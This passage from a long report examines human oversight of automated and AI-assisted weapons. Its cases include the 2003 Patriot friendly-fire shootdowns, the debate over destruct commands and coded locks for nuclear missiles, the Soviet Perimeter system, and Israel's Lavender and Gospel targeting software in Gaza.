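The only way left to stop the engagement in those seconds was to abort the missiles in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided that the tactical director had enough information to do so and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considers the board's conclusion hindsight bias, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a CENTCOM spokeswoman later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

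### Time, trust and unwillingness

The four explanations for a missing stop apply to the two shootdowns as follows.

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could stop it | No: the crew could have waited | Only after launch, when seconds remained |
| Nobody knew they should | Yes: the crew believed the classification | Yes: the director believed the missile report and misjudged his own order |
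| Nobody had the authority | No: the rules permitted the crew to fire on its own judgment | No: the director controlled the launchers |
| Somebody knew of the danger and chose to continue | No evidence | No evidence |

Lack of time only partly explains why the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. A minute is too short to investigate an unknown track thoroughly, but the crew could have waited without any special skill. To do so, it needed a reason to doubt the symbol on the display, and its training, equipment and isolation had left it without one.

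The US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, came to a similar view of both incidents. It identified three shortfalls: Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, air defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's operating methods were poorly suited to the war. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had taught crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

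At that ratio, even a very accurate system can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it would give about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be false. At an error rate of one in 1,000, there would be 41 false warnings, or 82% of the total, although the system would still classify 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. A crew that has seen it handle thousands of aircraft correctly may therefore place too much trust in its missile warnings, which are much less reliable than its overall record. By Hawley's count, two of the system's 11 engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft.

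A crew may fire despite its doubts if it considers a missile strike on its own position worse than destroying a friendly aircraft. Suppose it rates the first as a loss of 30 and the second as a loss of 10. If *q* is the probability that the track is friendly, the expected loss is 30 × (1 − *q*) from holding fire and 10 × *q* from firing. Holding fire is better only if *q* is above 75%, so at 60% the crew would fire even though it thought the aircraft was probably friendly.

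Crews feared large losses in 2003. Commanders worried that Iraqi ballistic missiles might carry chemical warheads, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was itself the target. But the inquiries describe people who believed the warnings, not people who suspected a mistake and fired anyway. Fear of losses probably had more effect beforehand, on the instructors and planners who taught crews to engage early. Crews might also have expected blame for letting a missile through, but neither the British inquiry nor the Defense Science Board listed fear of blame among the causes.

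The case of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shows the fear of a missed attack more clearly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy removed the frigate's captain from command. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off and flew towards the ship, and the crew mistook it for a fighter. The captain held fire while the ship broadcast warnings, then authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending as if to attack, although the ship's automated combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded a climb. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, blamed the misreading on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Because a person decided to fire and the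 system's data were right, neither requiring human approval nor distrusting the system more would have saved the airliner.

### Hawley's case against relying on supervision

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a highly automated weapon at all. He quotes an email from Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defence school, about the vigilance the job demands: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

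Operators who mostly watch a screen find it hard to stay alert, and they lose skills they no longer practise. When something unusual happens, they have to work out what the system is doing and what is in the air before they can judge whether to intervene. In Hawley's view, a weapon in automatic mode with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. US rules have long required "positive human control" over such systems, but he writes that nobody clearly defined the term and that having a person at the console was often enough to satisfy the requirement.

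He still wants the Army to use automation, because people who have to approve every shot may be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once, and a crew that trusts the system too little can also get people killed. He wants the Army to decide in advance which situations suit automatic mode, and to train crews on difficult cases until they know when the system is likely to be wrong.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. One of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". He concedes his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than when or how often. But the British inquiry also pointed to trust in the system and to training that neglected false alarms, and the Army's board criticised "rote drills".

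ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, places even less responsibility on crews. It classes the brittleness and opacity of automated weapons as "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and argues that most of the conditions for oversight are fixed once a weapon is in service. This fits the Tornado shootdown, in which broad classification criteria were a major cause, better than the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the danger came from combining automatic mode with a standby order that commanders introduced during the war.

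People outside the control stations had known about the risks. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had already failed in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting repair. Crews had reported close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991. The news agency UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns. If unwillingness contributed to these deaths, it more likely did so in the years when the Army and the Pentagon left known faults unrepaired than in the minute before a launch.

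### What changed afterwards

The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Batteries now held fire by default and needed specific authorisation for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request it, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

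The Army later added more checks on engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong the most important change. But training became only slightly longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reports that in operational tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still happened, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no figures, so we cannot tell whether the errors had become rarer.

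The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations in May 2004. Both measures would help aircrew learn of an IFF fault, and neither depends on a Patriot crew doubting its display.

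### Friendly fire in recent conflicts

Faulty IFF and poor coordination contributed to another shootdown in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses the Aegis system, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Yemen's Houthis had been attacking the carrier group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. One missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed within one or two plane lengths of the second jet.

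The Navy published its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly and that the watch crew did not know it was not working. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Calls to cease fire were "ignored or unheard", in TWZ's summary of the report, and the case would come close to unwillingness only if the crew heard them and carried on.

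The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". They considered the incident entirely avoidable, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025). A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held those involved accountable, but the Navy published no penalties. It found the IFF fault on other ships too. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and introduced 15 training initiatives.

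The official record of a larger incident in 2026, during the American war with Iran, is much less detailed. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Early the next morning, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), published in September, cites Congressional Research Service data that also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. CENTCOM's announcement did not identify the weapon or the decisions that led to its use, so it does not show whether anyone had a chance to hold fire.

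The drone strike had just given Kuwait's defenders a reason to fear missing the next attack. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that the Army's investigation did not assign blame or recommend discipline. But no radar had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, so the outcome is a poor guide to how the Army would treat a crew that saw an attacker coming and held its fire.

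## Nuclear missiles that can be destroyed in tests but not in war

A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor after launch, but nobody can abort an American nuclear missile on its way to a target. The armed forces can destroy the same type of missile in flight during tests without a live warhead. In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024), John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, the head of a technology company, describe the lack of a recall command as a deliberate choice. Willingness matters earlier here than it did for the Patriot crews, because officials first have to decide whether a weapon should have a stop control at all.

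### How flight termination works

A rocket that veers off course can hit a town, so safety staff at a launch range draw limits on a map before each flight. They track the rocket while computers continually calculate where it would land if its thrust stopped immediately. If that point approaches a limit, the range safety officer sends a coded radio command. Explosive charges then break open the rocket's fuel tanks or motor casing, which ends the thrust and keeps the debris away from people.

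On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died. Its two solid-fuel boosters came loose and kept flying under power, unguided. About 37 seconds later the range safety officer sent the destruct command, and the charges blew both boosters open. This removed a danger to people below, though it could not help the crew.

The range safety officer worked for the Air Force, which ran the range, while NASA ran the shuttle. A launch director who destroys a rocket loses the vehicle and perhaps years of work, so has reason to hope it will recover. The range safety officer's job is to protect the public, and written rules specify in advance when to act. In terms of the decision model, this arrangement gives the power to stop a flight to someone who loses little by using it.

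Newer rockets can destroy themselves without the officer's command. An onboard computer compares the rocket's position with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and fires the charges if the rocket crosses one. This automatic system works even if the radio link to the ground fails. SpaceX relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

A computer that checks a missile's course would be little help against a nuclear missile launched by mistake. The missile could fly exactly the course its owner had programmed, so the computer would detect nothing wrong. Only people who knew the launch was a mistake could decide to stop it.

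Test crews do use the discretionary version on missiles. Seed Daily reported that the Air Force aborted a test flight of a Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, in midair. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) reports that a range safety officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II submarine missile during the third test of that model.

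### Frankel's proposal

Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted operational missiles to accept a similar command. He pointed out that a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union already seemed to require one. Under the agreement, a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accidental or unauthorised launch must immediately make "every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched archives and questioned former officials, but found no official American study of how to do this after launch.

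His system would work in five steps:

1. Satellites, radar or sensors at the silo detect the launch.
2. The report goes to a control centre.
3. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to abort.
4. The centre sends a destruct code to the missile, normally through a satellite.
5. The centre tells the target country what has happened, and where to look.

The radio equipment would be ordinary. Frankel calculated that a satellite in a high orbit would need no more than 12 watts to reach a receiver on the re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. Allen and Levin estimate that a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia from the United States. Radio commands could reach it for most of that time, until roughly the last minute, when hot gas around the re-entry vehicle blocks the signal.

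Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest way to stop it, but the target country could not tell that the disarming had worked and might retaliate. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, though an attacker could fake one. Frankel therefore also considered setting off the warhead in space at very low power, because X-ray detectors on satellites could confirm the explosion.

Frankel would separate the launch and destruct functions at every level of command that lacks the right to order a launch. The president would hold both powers, since only someone with the right to launch can say which launches are unauthorised. The separation therefore protects against a rogue officer or a misunderstood order. A president who launched by mistake could reconsider and destroy the missiles, but no one would make that judgment independently, as a range safety officer does in a test.

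### Could an enemy use the destruct code?

General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, feared that a recall or self-destruct device would let well-informed enemy agents turn the weapons into duds. Allen and Levin quote the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that SAC refused to put the self-destruct devices used on test missiles on operational ones because the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight.

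Guessing a code is the easier threat to deal with. Frankel proposed a random string of 32 binary digits, which has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the receiver accepts only 100 attempts before it stops listening, the enemy's chance of success is

100 / 2³² ≈ 1 in 43 million.

For a force of 400 missiles, each with its own code, the chance of destroying even one would be about 1 in 107,000. A longer code would lower that chance further at almost no cost.

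An enemy might instead intercept a new code as the missile field sends it to the control centre. Frankel would disguise it with a random key that both sides already hold. The sender compares the code and the key digit by digit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, as in his six-digit example:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Destruct code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Secret key | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| Transmitted message | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

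The control centre compares the message with the key by the same rule and recovers the code. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, because any six-digit code could have produced this message. The method is secure only if the key is random and nobody uses it twice.

The risk of spies stealing the destruct codes is harder to rule out. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate groups, so that a thief at one missile field could affect only a small part of the force, and splitting each code between several centres. He also proposed a disable code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. Leaders could send it once they had irrevocably decided on war, which would make any stolen destruct codes useless.

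An officer who launched without permission could use the disable code to make the missile unstoppable, so Frankel wanted to keep these codes high in the chain of command, even if leaders passed the launch codes down. Neither code protects against a hidden flaw in the receiver. Allen and Levin want an abort link in Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman III, but they acknowledge that their scheme assumes nobody has tampered with the electronics. Frankel's arithmetic is a good response to the fear that someone could guess a code, but it can't be used to estimate the risk of sabotage.

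### Would it make missiles less reliable?

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked adding parts that could fail. If a destruct device mistakenly destroyed one missile in 100, a force of 400 would lose four. That loss would be unlikely to encourage anyone to attack the remaining 396.

A fault common to every device is more serious. If there were a 1% chance that the same defect would destroy all 400 missiles, the average loss would still be four, but the whole force could be lost at once. This is a good reason to use different designs on land and at sea. The United States carries about half of its active arsenal on submarines, according to Allen and Levin, so those weapons could survive a defect in the land-based force.

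### Would a recall command weaken deterrence?

The effect on deterrence is the hardest to judge, partly because a destruct command could strengthen or weaken it. Both superpowers had arrangements for *launch on warning*, in which a country fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. Frankel argued that an enemy may doubt such a threat because leaders have so little time to be sure the warning is real. According to an issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, an American president would have at most 12 minutes to decide. With a destruct command, leaders could launch and then use about 20 minutes of flight time to check the warning. Frankel thought this would make the threat more credible.

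A recall command might also make leaders more willing to launch. Suppose that, out of 100 false alarms, a president without the command launches once, while a president with it launches ten times but aborts 95% of those launches. The average number of launches that reach their targets falls from 1 to 0.5, but the other side sees missiles coming ten times instead of once and may fire back before the abort. Frankel considered whether a president might use the command to "play chicken" but thought it unrealistic. His case is strongest for accidental and unauthorised launches, where having the command would not have led anyone to fire.

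A human can also stop the process before a launch. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was under strong pressure to act, but he suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation instead of immediately passing the warning to his superiors. None came, because sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

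Critics of launch on warning have made little progress in ending it. William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, recommended cancelling the option of launching under attack, but the government disregarded his advice, according to the National Security Archive (2019). George W. Bush criticised the high alert level as a presidential candidate. Former senator Sam Nunn took up the idea of self-destruct devices, arguing that they would be cheaper and more effective than missile defence against an accidental launch (Cole, 2001). NTI later asked the Biden administration to re-examine the devices as part of a wider safety review.

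### Why giving up a stop can be an advantage

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain in bargaining by limiting their own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who hoped to scare it away may decide not to attack. The army gains only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone.

Nuclear retaliation raises the same problem. After an attack, the victim's leaders may see little point in killing millions of people in return. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker if there is no retaliation and costs it 100 if there is. If *r* is the probability of retaliation, the attacker expects to gain

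(1 − *r*) × 10 − *r* × 100.

This is positive only when *r* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the attacker thinks the victim would probably be too afraid to retaliate, it may attack. A machine that retaliates automatically and cannot be stopped brings *r* close to 100%, so the attacker does not attack.

But the machine will also retaliate if it wrongly detects an attack. If it has a 1% chance of making that mistake each year, the chance over 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If people with a stop caught nine out of ten of these mistakes, the chance would fall to about 4%. The stop would also make retaliation less certain, but in this example even a 50% chance of retaliation is far more than enough to deter an attack. A country that gives up its stop may therefore accept a much higher risk of accident for deterrence it does not need.

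Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. Two countries in a crisis may deliberately take steps that they may not be able to control, each hoping that the other will back down first. The risk of an accident becomes part of the threat, so a country that makes its weapons safer may also lose bargaining power. This is an extreme form of strategic pressure against using a shutdown control, because stopping the weapon seems to help the enemy.

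### Perimeter

The argument for keeping a stop fails if the attacker expects to kill everyone who could order retaliation. Soviet planners feared such an attack as American submarine missiles became more accurate. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. If the leadership had been killed, Perimeter would launch command rockets that broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

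The command rocket is the best-established part of Perimeter. Soviet engineers tested it between 1979 and 1986, and the system entered service in January 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that the system was still operational. How much Perimeter can do without people is less certain, and former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about it.

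| Who gave the account | Claim about automation |
|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces (1992) | Once activated in a crisis, sensors would trigger the launch of all missiles automatically |
| Andrian Danilevich, former General Staff officer (1992) | Planners considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev, former Communist Party defence adviser (1993) | The system was operational by the early 1980s, but people had to activate it |
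| Viktor Surikov, former deputy director of a missile research institute (1993) | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev rejected it |

Surikov added that Akhromeyev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had also claimed that the system existed. The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter. He said that it was largely inactive until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared for 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down. If the links had failed, it transferred the authority to launch to the officers in a protected bunker.

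On this account, Perimeter has an automatic stop, and the officers in the bunker can also choose to stop a launch. RAND, an American research organisation, instead describes a system that can launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", and treats a false signal of attack as one route to accidental war. Yarynich's version also allows a launch without the national leadership, but people in the bunker would still decide whether to launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether those officers would refuse, or how much they would know about what had happened above ground.

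Secrecy makes Perimeter a poor example of Schelling's commitment, because an enemy cannot fear a threat it does not know about. The Soviet Union did not advertise the system, and most public accounts came after the country collapsed. Yarynich said its purpose was to let leaders who received an uncertain warning activate Perimeter and wait, confident that their deaths would not prevent retaliation. If he is right, a system that sounds like a loss of control may have reduced the pressure to launch on a false alarm. The threat has since become public. In 2025 former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev referred to Dead Hand in a dispute with Donald Trump, who announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

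### Coded locks and the eight zeros

Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. PALs act before launch, but many officers objected to them for the same reason that SAC rejected a destruct command: they feared that a lock might fail, or that the code might not arrive, just when they needed the weapon. The officers also stood to lose some of their independence.

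President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The Navy resisted them until the mid-1990s. The retired submarine commanders Frankel consulted were "implacably opposed" to PALs but showed some preference for a destruct command if forced to choose. A destruct command leaves a commander free to fire, which a PAL can prevent, but lets someone else destroy the missile after launch.

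The best-known dispute about these controls concerns a different lock, in the underground centres from which crews launch Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, claimed that until 1977 the lock's code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. In a 2004 essay he alleged that the Air Force cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

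Blair (2015) replied with extracts from the Air Force's own documents. Under a technical manual in force in June 1973, crews were to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering another code, so a crew member only had to turn a switch. By March 1978 the checklist included a step for entering an unlock code.

The manual refers to normal conditions, so crews might have used a different code in wartime, but the missing step makes that unlikely. SAC's official history for 1977 is stronger evidence. It records a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them. Crews would then receive a code only with a launch order. This implies that before the change, crews already had the code they needed to unlock the missiles. The documents support Blair on this point, but they do not show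 why the Air Force had arranged it that way.

The Air Force accepted a stronger lock because Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would then need to sleep during their shifts. With one of the two officers asleep, the rule that they watch each other would no longer protect the missiles, so SAC needed a technical barrier.

### Human control today

The US Defense Department promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of that agreement, but its published nuclear doctrine, revised the same month, reserves the decision for its president.

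These positions concern the decision to launch. A country can honour all of them and still have missiles that nobody can recall, because a person will have ordered the attack. The US command system was designed "to speedily enable, not block" the president's use of a prepared strike option, according to Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020). The Pentagon's war room turns the president's decision into a launch order and sends it directly to the crews.

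The Arms Control Association published a more reassuring account, in which redundant safeguards make it far easier to prevent a launch than to enable one. An Air Force officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* also says that no single failure could cause a launch. These accounts and Blair's can all be right, because the safeguards protect against accidents and unauthorised launches, while Blair is concerned about a valid order from a mistaken president.

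The safeguards may also weaken once a war has begun. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, consider a president who orders a limited strike and, fearing that communications will fail, also sends a universal unlock code. Crews could then launch all their missiles without further presidential authorisation. If the president later decided against more strikes, the military would have to bring new codes and equipment to every missile base and submarine before the locks worked again. That often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines may need weeks to return to port.

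## Israel's AI-generated target lists in Gaza

During the war in Gaza, Israeli officers approved hundreds of air strikes a day, many on targets that software had suggested. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israeli procedures required a person to approve every strike, but officers and the army disagree about how much that approval meant. The case is the main example of *target drift*, in which a weapon or targeting system comes to attack more things than its users first intended, or different things.

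### From data to strike

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined several of the Israeli army's digital tools. Lavender gives people in Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, produces lists of buildings to attack. "Where's Daddy?" uses phone locations to alert officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this, but did not confirm how it works. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, also describes Fire Factory, a system for planning air strikes quickly. The army first used it in combat in 2021.

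Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Its developers start with people the army already believes to be militants, and the software looks for characteristics they share, then searches for those characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include belonging to a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Nobody has confirmed which of the unlabelled people are civilians, so the developers can't count false alarms directly from the training data.

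The officers' and the army's accounts together suggest the following sequence, with a chance to say no at every step:

1. The software scores people or suggests buildings. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a potential target.
2. An intelligence analyst reviews the suggestion and can reject it.
3. Officers decide which people to enter into a tracking program, which alerts them when a person appears to be at home.
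4. Officers choose a bomb and estimate how many civilians it would kill. If the estimate is above the permitted number, they do not attack.
5. A commander approves or refuses the strike.

### What the officers described

The best-known account, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), is a joint investigation with its sister publication Local Call, based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. Four of them said the Lavender system had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative.

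The account of the 20-second review also came from B., who said that he spent this long on each target and checked only that the person was a man. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the other group Lavender covers, have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that any woman Lavender marked was a mistake.

The 10% error rate comes from the army's own check. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 by mistake. After this check, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

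It is unclear what the sample measured. The article first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying an affiliation with Hamas, then says the other 10% were not members of its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government would count as correct only under the first definition. If the staff used that definition, more than 10% of the people on the list may have been non-fighters.

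The figure of 37,000 is also not the number of people the army attacked. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army approved Lavender's lists for general use at about the time E. said the bombing ended. Another officer said that tracking expanded to everyone on the lists a few weeks later. They may have served in different units, but their accounts do not fit into a single timeline.

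Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior suspect. They said it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions when the target was a battalion or brigade commander.

### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) denies that its tools select targets on their own or replace analysts. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. The Gospel suggests buildings that may have a military use. According to the IDF, an analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's conclusion. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, and must weigh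 the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm in each case. The IDF argues that the tools reduce errors by helping analysts find relevant information.

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF added that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that its policy on who is a lawful target had not changed during the war. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields by placing fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. The six officers agreed with this to some degree.

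Much of the IDF's account concerns what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did, so parts of both accounts could be true. But the accounts conflict over what the software does. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But in a February 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool using the same technology. According to +972 Magazine, the lecturer said his team ranked people and set a threshold for attack, though he stressed that humans made the decisions.

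The lecture makes it hard to accept that Lavender was merely a database, but it does not show how carefully analysts worked in October 2023. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris that compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

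### How the range of targets widened

The officers said that before the war, the army used the term "human target" for senior militants it was prepared to kill at home even when civilians were present. Analysts checked each target's rank, address and movements. After 7 October, the army applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. This was not illegal in itself, because the laws of war allow attacks on members of an organised armed group whatever their rank. However, they forbid a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and killing a junior fighter usually brings less advantage.

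The score threshold also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, while their superiors shouted at them to find more targets. At times, a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. Another officer said that he had once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

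Lowering the threshold can make an earlier accuracy check misleading. Suppose a high threshold marks 20,000 people, including 2,000 civilians, an error rate of 10%. Officers then lower it and add 10,000 people with less certain scores, half of them civilians. The longer list has 7,000 civilians among 30,000 names, or 23%, but officers who rely on the original check will still think the list is 90% accurate.

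B. said that officers were permitted to kill up to 15 civilians for each junior suspect in the first week, and that the limit then fell to five and later rose again. He said the limit of five made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. If he is right, a limit fixed in advance prevented strikes that officers were otherwise ready to carry out, until someone raised it. By comparison, the American general Peter Gersten said that the limit for a low-level commander in the campaign against Islamic State was typically zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

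An earlier investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, describes similar changes in attacks on buildings. It draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, who said the army used the term "power targets" for high-rises and public buildings that it bombed partly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Before the war, its protocols allowed such attacks only on empty buildings. The journalists found at least two residential high-rises that the air force destroyed without warning during the war. The air force's chief of staff said all its attacks had a legitimate military target, but he confirmed that it had stopped using small warning strikes on roofs "where there is an enemy".

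According to figures in the same investigation, the IDF struck 15,000 targets in the 35 days to 10 November, or about 430 a day, compared with between about 100 and 190 a day in its four previous major operations in Gaza. Intelligence sources said the air force ran out of targets with military value during the 2021 operation. Software that suggests new targets removes this limit. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its AI-based system produced 100 a day.

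Pressure for more targets may also have come from the government. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* ("The genocidal Israeli army") summarises a later investigation by +972 Magazine. According to the summary, the chief of staff told the cabinet after 48 hours that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not hit 5,000. TRT Haber belongs to Turkey's state broadcaster and is openly hostile to Israel, so this second-hand report should be treated with caution.

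People can also widen a target list without an algorithm. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, an article on a progressive American news site, summarises testimonies that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz gathered from former intelligence personnel. One veteran said reservists with no intelligence experience searched for the least important targets they could find and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Another said the army attacked Hamas drivers. If these accounts are accurate, the army would probably have expanded its lists even without Lavender, though more slowly.

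### Human choices and software errors

Some civilians were on the lists because of choices about whom to attack, and others because of mistakes in the data or software. This matters for oversight because a better algorithm would not correct a deliberate choice. The officers gave examples of both, and most of those cases would have passed B.'s 20-second check.

| What happened | Human choice or software error | Would checking for a man's voice catch it? |
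|---|---|---|
| Officers lowered the threshold | Human choice | Only if the person was a woman |
| Developers trained Lavender on civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives | Human choice that caused software errors | Only if the person was a woman |
| A civilian had the same name and nickname as a militant | Software error | Only if the civilian was a woman |
| A militant gave his phone to his son or brother | Software error caused by old data | No |

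An officer who had worked with the developers objected to the data chosen to train Lavender, arguing that the system would learn the communication patterns of civil defence workers and then mark other civilians who behaved similarly. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal scholar, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law.

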